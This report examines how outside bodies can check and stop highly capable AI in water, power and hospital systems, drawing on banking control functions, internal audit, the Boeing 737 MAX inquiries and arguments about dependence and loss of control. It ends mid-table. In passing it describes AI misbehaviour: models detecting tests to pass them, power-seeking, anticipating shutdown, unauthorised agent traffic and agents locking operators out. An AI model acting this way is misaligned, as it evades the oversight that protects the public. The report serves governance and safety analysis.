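# Societal control functions for highly capable AI in critical infrastructure

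## What counts as a societal control function

A societal control function is a role or mechanism that checks an activity on the public's behalf and can restrain it when something goes wrong. Its authority covers more than one operator or comes from outside the operator. A food inspector who can shut a restaurant kitchen is one example. These functions matter because companies are building highly capable AI into power grids, water supply, hospitals, transport and communications, where a failure would hurt many people who had no say in installing it.

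### A term from banking

A bank earns money by taking risks, and the people who take those risks have reasons to play them down. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Corporate governance* (2026), the international guidance on the subject, banks therefore keep three "control functions" separate from the business they check. Risk management measures and limits the bank's exposures, compliance looks for breaches of law and policy, and internal audit examines whether the whole arrangement works. Risk managers should take no part in earning revenue. If a bank removes its chief risk officer, the board should approve the removal and the bank should disclose it publicly. Compliance staff should report directly to the board, according to *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements.

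The Basel definition covers assessment, reporting and assurance, none of which stops an activity. Some banks also give the chief risk officer a veto on the committee that approves credit. Infrastructure needs this stronger kind of control, so this report defines a control function as a role or mechanism whose job is to check an activity and, where needed, restrain it, separate from the people who carry it out. The bank's three functions are also internal controls, which a company sets up over its own activities and which answer to its own management or board, whereas a societal control function has to answer to someone else.

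### One water utility

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health, security or the economy. A town's water utility is a convenient example because it has few parts: sources, pumps, valves, pipes, and tanks that hold a reserve.

The computers and devices that monitor or move this equipment are called operational technology (OT), as distinct from office systems such as billing. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, sorts such systems into levels. At the utility, the lowest level holds the sensors, pumps and valves. Above them, local controllers start or stop a pump by fixed logic. Operators watch the network from a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system at the next level,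 and the business network is at the top. In late 2025 CISA placed predictive machine learning mostly in the operational levels and language models mostly in the business network, perhaps working on data that staff had copied from the OT side. The level greatly affects the harm a model can do, from giving bad advice in the office to draining a tank if it can write commands to the SCADA system.

Engineers expect controllers to fail and put safeguards behind them. If the software that runs a pump doesn't stop it when a tank is full, a float switch on the pump's power supply cuts the motor. The switch is a protection layer, a safeguard meant to prevent harm when the layers before it have failed. If the software and the switch relied on the same level sensor, one broken sensor would disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. When a controller is too complex to verify, engineers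 can use runtime assurance, in which a simple, verified mechanism watches the controller and takes over before it crosses a safety limit. A water utility also needs a fallback, a way to deliver water without the AI system, such as staff who can still run the pumps by hand.

### What makes an AI system "unbounded"

Unbounded AI means AI whose tasks and actions do not fall within a fixed set that engineers could specify and test in advance. The phrase is not standard, and other sources use related terms differently. Mateusz's *Bounded AI might be viable* takes up a framing in which a system's impact is unbounded because nobody can interrupt it. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) takes the word "bounded" from the economist Herbert Simon, who held that decision-makers with limited time and information settle for a plan that is good enough. An agent that is bounded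 in Simon's sense can easily still take actions that engineers could not specify and test in advance, which is what matters to a water utility.

Pump scheduling shows the contrast. Ürkmez, Kallesøe and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks*, designed a controller and tested it on a model of the network in Randers, a medium-sized Danish town. The controller has one aim, to minimise the pumps' electricity cost, and one kind of action, to set the flow through each pump. It predicts the tanks with an equation of this form:

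next tank levels = A × current levels + B × pump flows + C × forecast demand + w

A, B and C are fixed tables of numbers that the researchers derived from simulations, and w represents all the errors in the model and the forecast. The controller plans several steps ahead so that no tank overfills or runs low for any w inside a set fixed beforehand. It applies the first step of the plan, measures the tanks and plans again. An inspector could write down everything this program can do. The guarantee holds only while w stays inside the set. A burst main might push it outside, but engineers know the set's limits in advance.

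A general agent can plan, write code and call tools, which means that it can have other software carry out actions. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* distinguishes executing code specified in advance from pursuing a goal by generating a course of action, as such an agent does. An agent with the goal of cutting the utility's energy bill might reschedule the pumps, but it might also write a new scheduling program, e-mail the electricity supplier, or alter a tank limit that looks like a typing error. Its possible actions depend on which systems it can access. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) distinguishes the effects that a system's construction allows from those that its rules and monitoring cover. Incidents come from effects that the system can produce but no rule covers, and in AI systems the range of possible effects keeps changing.

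Designers can also combine the two kinds. *WaterAdmin* (Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read event schedules, weather reports and staff instructions for a simulated network of 97 nodes. The model turned these into targets, such as expected demand on a five-level scale, and a specialised optimiser controlled the pumps and valves. The researchers did not let the language model control the equipment because they expected it to choose impossible or unsafe settings, get stuck on poor solutions and respond too slowly. Their default model was GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so poor solutions and slow responses may be less of a problem with newer models.

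This design limits what the language model can act on, but the model could still misread an instruction from the fire brigade and produce the wrong pressure target. The narrow optimiser also did not keep the network within its limits. Even in the best configuration, the violation rate for minimum pressure was about 15 per cent. *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (2026), a project on water losses in Jordan, moves further towards a general agent. It uses language models' ability to plan and to call functions in external systems, together with live SCADA data.

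### Control and oversight

People often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably, including in AI regulation. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reviewed how management research and AI policy use the two words, then distinguished them. They define control as operational, acting before or during an event. Examples are a hard limit in the software and a person who can shut the system down. Oversight either belongs to policy and governance or comes after the event, as an accident report or a lawsuit for damages does. Some oversight aims at prevention, such as an alarm that flags odd behaviour. But an alarm can prevent an event only if somebody can then act on the machine, so preventive oversight requires control.

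Control requires somebody to decide what the system may do, either by setting limits in advance or by judging in real time. Unbounded AI makes both harder, and Manheim and Homewood conclude that if nothing constrains a system's scope of action, designing controls to limit its failures becomes impossible. That is a strong claim, and it applies to the agent as a whole. The float switch still cuts the motor regardless of which software gave the order, but it protects only against an overflow that somebody foresaw.

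The boundary between oversight and control also depends on how one defines the system. If a production line has a human inspector at the end, one can describe the inspector as overseeing the machine, or treat the line and the inspector as one system with a control inside it. The same ambiguity affects regulators. An official's decision that a plant must close is governance, and therefore oversight in this scheme, while carrying out the order and stopping the pumps is control. A societal control function needs both the decision and its execution, with a working connection between them.

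*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical control, the practical ability to monitor, limit or stop a system, from institutional control, which exists when identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that technical control should be used. A utility might have a working off switch that no employee feels entitled to press. It would then lack stop authority, the recognised power to order a halt or a limit, which is more than the power to warn or advise.

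Rosenbacke and colleagues break control into four abilities. Someone must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, stop the system and reverse what it did. At the water utility, this could mean noticing that chlorine doses are drifting, questioning the choice to leave an agent in charge of them, taking the agent off the job and restoring the old settings. Reversal often fails in practice, since water can't be recalled once people have drunk it. Such decisions can be controlled only before their effects become irreversible. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want the person in charge to have something to lose by staying silent. Their case rests on reasoning and on fifty older institutions, from referees to flight recorders, which they offer as illustrations, not proof. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

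### What losing control means

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, define loss of control as a situation in which human oversight, in the broad everyday sense, fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. Official definitions differ in strictness, as a comparison in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) shows. The European Commission's definition covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition in the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, covers systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. If an agent locked a utility's staff out for a weekend, but the staff knew they could replace the servers on Monday, the incident would meet the Commission's definition but not the report's.

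These definitions all concern control of the AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from what people want. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, through a repeating loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Control always belongs to someone in particular and exists at some level. A developer may keep full control of its model while a town loses control of its water supply. The town can also keep control of its water supply after the developer loses control of the model, if it can keep its taps running whatever the AI does.

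### A working test

Four questions follow from these distinctions.

1. For whom does the body or mechanism act? It has to be the public.
2. Over whom does it have authority? It must reach several operators, or reach one from outside.
3. Is it independent of the operator? Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask who can dismiss the checker and who pays. NASA has a separate team check its most safety-critical software, under separate managers and on a separate budget.
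4. Can it change the outcome in time?

The question about time has a simple arithmetic:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is done

A body can count as a societal control function for one kind of harm but not another, depending on whether it can act in time. Suppose a town's water tank holds 2,000 cubic metres and a faulty schedule drains it by 500 cubic metres an hour, so that it is empty in four hours. An authority that needs a day to issue an order is too slow to prevent this, but quick enough to deal with pipe corrosion that takes months to hurt anyone.

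### Five cases

| Case | Acts for the public | Authority | Independent of the operator | Changes the outcome in time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety regulator that can close a plant | Yes | Many operators, from outside | Usually | For slow harms | Passes for slow harms |
| Grid reliability coordinator | Yes | Many operators | Varies | Often, within minutes | Passes, sometimes narrowly |
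| Accident investigator | Yes | Can inquire, cannot order | Yes | No | Oversight |
| Developer's safety team | No | Its own company's models | No | Often | Internal control |
| Voluntary pledge | In intention | Signatories only | No | Only if the signatory chooses | Fails |

Whether a regulator qualifies depends on its willingness to use its powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. A regulator can also erode its own independence. The US aviation regulator let Boeing do many of the safety checks on its own 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. Enforcement is harder in infrastructure because closing a water plant to stop its AI also stops the water supply. Without a fallback, the regulator can hardly carry out a threat to close the plant.

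A reliability coordinator monitors the high-voltage grid across the territory of many power companies. In North America it can order them to switch lines or cut off customers to prevent a wider blackout. It may have no power over a company's AI system, but it still meets the criterion for control because it can change the state of the grid, which is the control Chin and colleagues care about. It meets this criterion only while staff can carry out its orders on equipment that the AI also commands. The case for its independence is weaker, because some coordinators, including the Tennessee Valley Authority, own power plants and lines themselves.

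An accident investigator is independent and acts for the public, but starts work only after the harm is done. Manheim and Homewood class accident reporting as oversight, though they still value it because it helps prevent repeats, warns other firms and gives managers a reason to be careful. If fifty utilities run the same AI agent, however, a finding at one may come before a similar accident at the other forty-nine. A regulator with the authority to stop the agent could act on that finding straight away, and the investigator would then provide the detection half of a control function.

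A developer's safety team may have better technical control than anyone else on the list. It can restrict a model for every customer at once, and it is an outsider to the water utility. It does not qualify as a societal control function, however, because it answers to the developer's management, which pays its members and can dismiss them. Outside evaluators come closer. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies to giving such evaluators the same access as employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that evaluators working inside the company can still only observe and warn. They would also pay evaluators from a pooled fund and give the power to order a stop to someone who does not report to the chief executive. A team on those terms could qualify for the developer's own decisions, such as releasing a model, but not for what a utility later does with the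 model.

A company's pledge to pause most clearly fails to qualify as a societal control function, because the company itself decides when to pause. The pledge also gives it no power to slow other companies. A contract that gives an outsider the power to stop the work would qualify, but only for companies that sign it and only while they remain in it. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who propose such a contract, concede that a company facing a costly stop could withdraw, restructure or move the work to another jurisdiction.

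## How societal controls differ from a company's internal controls

A company that runs a power grid or develops AI models usually employs people to check its work. Like a regulator's inspectors, they look for faults, ask for evidence and press managers to fix what they find. But they work for the company, so they weigh its losses and not its customers'. A competent internal team can therefore approve a project that a competent regulator would refuse.

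### The three lines model

According to Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), most listed companies use the three lines model to divide up risk management. The standard description of the model comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a global professional association. At an electricity utility, the first line is the managers who run the control room and are responsible for its risks. The second is the risk and compliance staff, who advise and challenge those managers. The third is internal audit, which reports to the board.

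Auditors have a good deal of independence from managers. The board hires and fires the chief auditor, approves the audit plan and can meet the chief auditor without managers present. Auditors have access to whatever people and records they need. They don't make management decisions, because they would struggle to judge their own decisions impartially. An auditor who finds that an AI system keeps breaking voltage limits can tell the board, but can't order the control room to switch it off. Risk staff are less independent. The IIA considers them never fully separate from management, whatever their reporting line, because their advice is part of how managers make decisions.

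The IIA defines a control as any action that manages risk and makes an organisation more likely to meet its objectives. The board sets those objectives and the company's risk appetite, which is how much risk it will accept in pursuing them. The IIA counts the public among a company's stakeholders, but nothing in the model obliges a board to put the public first. The IIA's *Statements of Position* describes internal audit, the model's third line, as a leading practice that not all organisations have to adopt. Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a commentary by a software vendor, notes that the IIA reissued the model in July 2026 without changing its core.

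### Internal audit for AI companies

Schuett found no public sign of a third line at frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general models. He proposed that they set one up, mainly to test whether their other safety work can be trusted.

The auditors would start with the developer's tests for dangerous capabilities, which can mislead. The developer may never have tested for some capability, and laboratory results may not carry over to real use. The people who run the tests often built the model and want to release it. A model might also behave well only because it has detected the test. Auditors could sit in when staff discuss the results and challenge convenient interpretations. They could hire outside hackers to attack the company's defences. They could also check whether the company keeps its safety promises. Several developers have promised to pause if their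 safeguards fall short, but pausing is so expensive that the staff involved have strong reasons to find the safeguards adequate.

Schuett also wants auditors to take reports from whistleblowers. Suppose an engineer thinks a model is showing signs of seeking power, and the research lead threatens to fire anyone who says so. The auditors could take the matter to the board without the information leaving the company. The board could then delay the release, which the auditors could not do themselves.

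*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of the model, its surrounding systems and the company's governance. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they go out of date fastest because users find new ways around its safeguards. Audits of the surrounding systems cover, for example, access controls, monitoring and incident response. Audits of governance, which cover who may decide what, are the cheapest and stay valid longest, but they can miss technical problems. In 2017, for example, the credit-reporting company Equifax had documented risk policies but left a known software flaw unpatched, and attackers exploited it.

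Audits can also lag behind model releases. High-risk areas are usually audited once a year, but Gomez and colleagues estimate that major model releases are roughly 110 days apart, so three could occur between audits. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks but gives weaker assurance. Gomez and colleagues suggest combining annual audits with rapid reviews, using automated monitoring where it works, under a chief auditor inside the company who can bring in outside specialists.

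Both papers concern the developer. A utility that buys the model has its own auditors, who know the grid but probably can't inspect the model. The developer's auditors can, but they know little about the grid. Both teams could do their jobs properly and still miss a fault in how the model interacts with the grid.

### Whose losses count

| | Internal control | Societal control |
|---|---|---|
| Whose losses count | The company's, including fines and lost customers | Everyone's |
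| Source of authority | The board | Law, or a contract that lets an outsider act |
| Reach | One company | Several operators, or one operator from outside |
| Access to information | Broad and continuous | Whatever the law or contract secures, which may be little |
| Independence | From managers, but not from the company | From the company, though not always from the industry |
| When the controller fails | The board can replace the auditor, and shareholders bear part of the loss | The public bears the loss, and courts or legislators have to correct the controller |

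An example with invented figures shows how much the first row matters. An electricity utility is considering an AI dispatcher, a system that decides which power plants run and when. It would save the company $5 million a year, but each year it would carry a 1 per cent chance of an outage that would cost the company $50 million and its customers $2 billion. The expected yearly loss, which is the chance of the outage times its cost, is $0.5 million for the company and $20 million for the customers.

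Company alone: 5 − 0.5 = a gain of $4.5 million a year

Company and customers: 5 − 0.5 − 20 = a loss of $15.5 million a year

The company's risk manager should approve the dispatcher and a regulator should refuse it, even if they agree on every fact, because the regulator also counts customers' losses. The dispatcher is worth having for the company as long as the yearly chance of an outage stays below 10 per cent. If customers' losses are included, the chance has to stay below about 0.24 per cent, or one outage in roughly 410 years. When the chance is between those two figures, better internal control would not change the company's decision to approve the dispatcher.

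Making the utility pay for its customers' losses would change its decision, up to a point. If it had to compensate them for 22.5 per cent of their losses, the dispatcher would only just break even. But a company can't lose more than it owns. If the utility were worth less than $500 million, a 1 per cent chance of losing everything would be an expected loss of less than the $5 million saving, so it would approve the dispatcher even if the law made it liable for the whole $2 billion.

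A regulator could also approve the dispatcher on the condition that the utility maintains a manual fallback. Suppose the fallback costs $1 million a year and cuts the customers' loss in an outage from $2 billion to $100 million. The dispatcher would then bring a net gain of $2.5 million a year. The utility would not buy the fallback on its own, because all of the benefit goes to its customers.

The 1 per cent estimate is hard to check. A utility has a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without an outage if the annual risk is 1 per cent, and a 98 per cent chance if it is 0.24 per cent. Ten years without an outage therefore gives little evidence about which figure is right, and the 1 per cent estimate probably comes from the company or its supplier.

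Societal controls also differ from internal controls in reach. If fifty utilities installed the same AI dispatcher, the auditors at each company would see only their own 1 per cent chance of an outage each year. If the outages were independent, there would be about a 40 per cent chance of at least one somewhere each year. If they all came from one shared flaw, they could happen on the same day, and no utility could borrow power or repair crews from its neighbours.

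Public controllers can err in the other direction by refusing too much, because the public blames officials for blackouts but rarely for missed savings. If the true chance of an outage were 0.1 per cent, a refusal would cost the company and its customers a combined $3 million or so a year. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that any power to stop a system has the same problem, because a low threshold disrupts safe work and a high one lets danger through.

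### The case for relying on companies

Companies know far more about their own systems than outsiders do. Gomez and colleagues point out that staff auditors see how safety work goes in practice, remember what went wrong last time and can follow up on repairs. An outsider may see only the written procedure.

Internal auditors have an advantage in access, because giving outsiders more of it can make a model easier to steal. Anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, has the model. In-house auditors can examine the weights within the company's own defences, whereas an outside firm may need the company to share sensitive material more widely. Companies can reduce this risk by restricting what outsiders see and for how long. The evaluation group Apollo Research, for example, got limited, time-bound access to the internal reasoning of two OpenAI models. But each such arrangement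 takes work to set up.

Companies can also act quickly. A control-room manager can take a dispatcher offline in minutes, without a hearing or a legal order. And companies do lose money when things go wrong. Schuett cites Alphabet, Google's parent, whose share price fell 9 per cent, which reduced its market value by $100 billion, after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration.

These are good reasons to have strong internal controls, and a regulator would be foolish to do without them. But these reasons don't address the dispatcher example, where the company already knows everything and acts on it at once. Knowledge and speed help the public only if someone has a reason to use them for the public. Regulators have tried to supply that reason by delegating their authority to company employees, who do the checking on the regulator's behalf.

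### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the best-known case of this arrangement, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, let Boeing employees do part of the certification of the 737 MAX. The aircraft's new flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it was involved in both of the aircraft's fatal crashes. In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2022) lists the reliance on a single sensor, which measures the angle of the oncoming air, as the first safety issue.

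The FAA commissioned *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) from the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of FAA staff, NASA and foreign aviation authorities. According to Insurance Journal (2019), the panel found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design and that those specialists knew too little about MCAS, the flight control software. It also found signs that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on employees who held FAA authority. Boeing had not briefed regulators adequately on the software, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019).

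A year later, a congressional investigation reached a harsher verdict. According to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, it found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots, and that everyone on the programme could see the pressure to keep to schedule. Republicans on the committee called the report partisan. The earlier panel also faulted both Boeing and the FAA, and its findings are harder to dismiss as partisan because the FAA had set it up and employed some of its members.

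Boeing's stake in safety did not prevent any of this. Levin (2020) notes in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* that the crashes cost the company billions of dollars. A company that stands to lose heavily from a failure can still underestimate its likelihood, especially when a deadline is close and the failure is hypothetical.

The panel said that the amount of delegation does not by itself compromise safety if the FAA is sufficiently engaged, as quoted in AVweb's *Review Panel*. One of its main recommendations was to review staffing at the FAA office that oversees Boeing, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). So the main question is whether the regulator keeps enough experts of its own to know what it has delegated and to notice when the design changes.

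Regulators would find unbounded AI harder to understand. MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, was a fixed program with one job, and the FAA still did not understand it well enough. An AI agent at a utility can take on new tasks after an inspector has left, and its developer may replace the underlying model several times a year.

### A supervisor who can say no

The 737 MAX inquiries found two weaknesses, regulatory capture and lack of expertise, that any outside control of AI would have to deal with. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator, or someone who acts for it, comes to serve the industry instead of the public. The pressure on Boeing's delegated staff is a form of it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three measures relevant to both weaknesses.

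The first is a named owner for every consequential decision. The owner has to be a person, since a committee or a job title can't answer questions afterwards. Before anyone acts on the decision, a written record lists who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether the decision can be undone. Each AI agent also gets an entry, with an owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date after which the agent stops unless somebody renews it. The agent must not write its own log. Rosenbacke and colleagues want hospitals, utilities and other users of AI to keep the same record.

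At the utility, this would make it easy to find out who put the dispatcher in charge and who objected. But the owner is still an employee and, judging by the company's figures, would be right to approve the dispatcher. The record is an internal control that an outsider can also use.

The second measure places an outside supervisor in each frontier laboratory, with the power to stop any action on a short, published list. The list covers training runs above a stated amount of computing power, releases above a stated level of capability, and the operation of agents outside a closed test environment. A concern goes first to a named senior manager, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. Utilities would need their own list, which might include giving an agent permission to send commands to physical equipment. Rosenbacke and colleagues let each sector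 define its consequential decisions, subject to a common minimum.

The third measure is to publish how long each new generation of AI took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. The developer also states in advance what the checkers must finish before the next step can begin. Checking need not be faster than building. The concern is "review debt", in which a company trains or deploys a new model while serious questions about the last one remain open. The example cited is a 2026 incident at OpenAI. Engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July, although they worked inside the company and had full access.

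The supervisor is the most important of the three for preventing capture. The laboratories would pay supervisors jointly, so no laboratory could punish its own supervisor by withholding money. Supervisors would serve fixed terms and have to wait before taking a job at a laboratory. They would also have to record their decisions not to act, since a captured supervisor is more likely to do nothing than to do something outrageous. These measures protect a supervisor from one company better than from the industry as a whole, which would still provide the money and most of the future jobs. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that independence will never be complete, and aim to reduce the dependence and make it visible.

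The measures do less to address a lack of expertise. A long checking time could reveal that there are too few checkers, but publishing it would not train more. A short time can be misleading, because a team that doesn't understand the system might finish early. The supervisor would also depend on the laboratory to help interpret what it sees, much as the FAA depended on Boeing.

### Designing for overseers who fail

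In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) assumes that overseers will fail, either because they lack competence or because they have the wrong incentives. He adapts the idea from democratic theory that people can reasonably trust a government that builds distrust of officials into its institutions, through elections, courts and the separation of powers. He derives six principles for those who oversee AI. He wrote mainly about public bodies and worked from drafts of the EU's AI Act, but the principles apply to a utility's overseers too.

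The table gives his expectations for people who review an AI system's decisions after the fact, such as auditors. The utility examples are illustrative.

| Principle | Example at the utility | Effect on wrong incentives | Effect on competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | The regulator tests whether its inspectors actually catch faults | Helps | Helps |
| Periodical mandates | The utility has to change its outside auditor every few years | Helps | May harm |
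| Collective decisions | Three inspectors decide together | Helps | May help |
| Limited institutional powers | A second body can check the first one's rulings | Helps | May help |
| Justiciability and accountability | Customers can go to court when oversight fails | Helps | Helps |
| Transparency | The regulator publishes how its inspectors performed | Helps | Helps |

All six principles should help against capture. Compulsory rotation weakens an auditor's incentive to please the client in order to be hired again, and three inspectors are harder to win over than one. The effects on competence are less certain. Rotation may reduce it, because auditors need time to learn a complicated system and would have to leave just as they had learned it. Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of skill. He also notes that groups can amplify their members' errors, so adding inspectors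 doesn't guarantee better decisions.

These ratings are predictions from theory, and Laux did not test them. Even the three principles that he expects to help with competence mostly work indirectly. For example, a regulator that tests its inspectors can learn that they can't spot a faulty dispatcher, but it must then find people who can.

People qualified to supervise highly capable AI are scarce, and many of them work for the companies they would supervise. Schuett found few candidates with experience of both AI and auditing, and Rosenbacke and colleagues expect that supervisors will often have worked for an AI laboratory or will later join one. Strict rules against regulatory capture, such as long waiting periods between jobs, would shrink the pool further, while loose rules would fill the posts with people who expect to return to the industry. A regulator could ease this conflict by paying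 enough to keep specialists for a whole career, or by sharing them with other agencies so that a utility regulator, for example, does not need a full AI team of its own.

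## Theoretical arguments about controlling a more capable system

An outside supervisor must be able to judge whether a system should be switched off, and then switch it off. Both get harder when the system is more capable than the people checking it, and theorists disagree about how much harder. Most of them write about finance or AI in general, so it isn't obvious whether their arguments apply to a power grid, a hospital or a water utility.

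### Dependence

Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, argue that a financial authority could lose the ability to switch off its AI without anyone deciding to give that ability up.

1. An AI that does simple tasks well earns trust. Because it also costs less than staff, managers give it harder and more important tasks.
2. In time it performs functions that the authority can't do without.
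3. Switching it off would stop those functions, and officials would consider that risk unacceptable.
4. Officials will therefore leave it on, even if they don't fully understand it.

Danielsson and Uthemann don't think restricting the AI to giving advice would help. If officials rely on it to analyse a crisis, it may offer them one sensible option and one disastrous one, and they will have no analysis of their own to challenge it with.

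The trust in the first step can also be misplaced. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that trust grows in normal times, but the AI is least reliable in rare, extreme events, when the stakes are highest. A typical OECD country has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43, so an AI could earn trust for decades without facing one.

The third step is about cost, since the off switch still works. Suppose p is the chance that the AI is about to cause a serious accident, H is the harm from that accident, and D is the harm from running without the AI. If switching it off would prevent the accident, officials should do so when:

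p × H > D, or p > D / H

In a hypothetical hospital, an AI assigns beds and orders drugs, and an accident would do $200 million of harm. While staff can still fall back on paper and telephones, switching the AI off costs $2 million, so a 1 per cent chance of an accident is enough to justify doing so. Ten years later, the staff who knew the old procedures have left and switching it off costs $60 million, so the chance of an accident would have to be 30 per cent. If the cost rose above $200 million, switching the AI off would not be justified even if an accident were certain.

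The second step depends on the unstated assumption that nobody has kept another way of doing the work, which is plausible in finance. Exchanges now respond to sudden crashes by halting trading, but Danielsson and Uthemann expect this tool to stop working once AI is no longer confined to one market. Danielsson (2025) adds in *AI and financial stability* that AI systems at different institutions interact, and that an AI may anticipate an attempt to shut it down.

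An exchange can close for an hour and lose little more than an hour's trading, but electricity supply has to match demand from second to second, so whatever replaces a grid's AI has to take over at once. However, grids also have older equipment that does part of the vital work without AI. Protective relays disconnect faulty lines by fixed rules, and human dispatchers ran grids for decades with much simpler software. In hospitals, nurses can similarly work from paper charts and doctors can postpone routine operations, so a hospital without its AI would be slower and probably less safe, but it would still treat people.

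Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also argue in general terms that independent fallbacks, rehearsed switchover procedures and staff who keep their skills reduce the harm from an interruption, but offer no evidence from actual grids or hospitals.

A fallback can also stop working. If a grid company uses its AI to run lines closer to their limits and to coordinate thousands of home batteries, its operators may no longer be able to run the grid with the old procedures. A backup program built on the same AI model may share the main system's fault. Hospitals that lose the same AI on the same day can't take one another's patients. Someone also has to pay for the fallback, and the utility in the earlier dispatcher example had no reason to, because its customers got the benefit. So the dependence argument probably does apply to infrastructure wherever nobody outside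 the company requires a working fallback.

Danielsson and Uthemann expect financial authorities and banks to buy their analysis from the same few AI companies. An authority could then miss a bank's mistake because the authority's AI makes the same one. They recommend that authorities use different systems from the firms they regulate and consult several vendors on important questions. A utility regulator could follow the same advice.

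### The gap between capability and control

Many people worry that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to control it. Sienicki and Sienicki write this as a gap that changes over time:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is what AI systems can do that has real consequences. C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments, institutions and technical safeguards to understand, monitor, limit and interrupt those systems. If C_AI grows faster than C_control, the gap between them widens. Concluding that disaster follows also requires assuming that the gap will pass the point at which safeguards stop working. Sienicki and Sienicki accept the first step as arithmetic but say nobody has shown that it describes the real world, because neither quantity has an agreed measure.

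One could measure capability by the length of the tasks an agent completes, and control by the share of its harmful actions that a monitor catches, but subtracting 95 per cent from ten hours is meaningless. Converting both to scores between 0 and 1 wouldn't help, because the size of the gap between them, and how fast it seems to grow, would then depend on how one chose the scores. For the subtraction to mean something, capability would have to be expressed as the demand it places on particular safeguards.

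Even if capability and control could be measured on a common scale, knowing whether the gap between them was growing or shrinking wouldn't be enough to tell whether a system is safe. Suppose safeguards are adequate as long as G, capability minus control, stays below zero. At one utility, capability rises from 50 to 70 and control from 100 to 110, so G rises from −50 to −40. Its position is worse but still safe. At another, capability rises from 120 to 125 and control from 90 to 100, so G falls from 30 to 25, but the utility is still unsafe.

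A single score can also hide the most important weakness. If a utility improved its monitoring of pumps, billing and e-mail but left the chlorine controls unprotected, its average score would still rise. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore prefer a separate comparison for each way things could go wrong.

They add that control lags if developers change a system faster than overseers can assess the change and respond. Annual audits, for example, would lag behind companies that release a major model about every 110 days. A lag doesn't necessarily mean that control has failed, because existing limits may already cover the change, or the company can wait for overseers to assess it. More capable AI can also strengthen safeguards, so C_control can increase as C_AI does.

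Their conditions for practical intervention are more useful than the equation. An off switch stops one component, but the harm may come from a process that involves several systems and the people acting on their output. Six factors determine whether anyone can interrupt that process.

| Factor | At a water utility |
|---|---|
| Locating the process | Can staff tell which agent or program is changing the chlorine dose? |
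| Observing it | Do they see the changes while they can still act? |
| Authority | May the person on duty order a stop? |
| Isolation | Can they cut the agent off from the pumps and valves? |
| Dependence | How much of the work stops with it? |
| Independent fallback | Can they run the pumps some other way? |

Sienicki and Sienicki give no formula for combining the six. Some clearly can't replace others, since a utility with no authority to stop its agent gains little from seeing more of what it does. Fallback and isolation can also conflict. Ten spare copies of the agent would keep the water flowing if one failed, but staff would have eleven agents to stop instead of one.

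Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that a human reviewer's approval can become a formality. Someone who approves hundreds of actions an hour has no time to judge them. Automatic limits can help because they act on a warning sign before anyone understands the problem.

### Overseers who can't follow the reasoning

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, goes a step further and asks whether ordinary oversight makes sense at all when the overseers are much less capable. By "cognitive comparability" Rost means that the two sides think in roughly the same way and at roughly the same level. The argument has two premises:

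1. The usual checks on powerful institutions work because overseers can judge an institution's reasons and performance for themselves.
2. A far more capable AI would reason in ways that people could not follow, even with full access to its workings.

Rost concludes that several checks that look separate would fail together. To test this, Rost takes six dimensions from political theory and AI safety research and applies each to an existing institution, then to a hypothetical AI.

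| Dimension | Requirement | Existing example | Problem with a far more capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | A secret risk score in US criminal sentencing | Nobody can follow the reasons |
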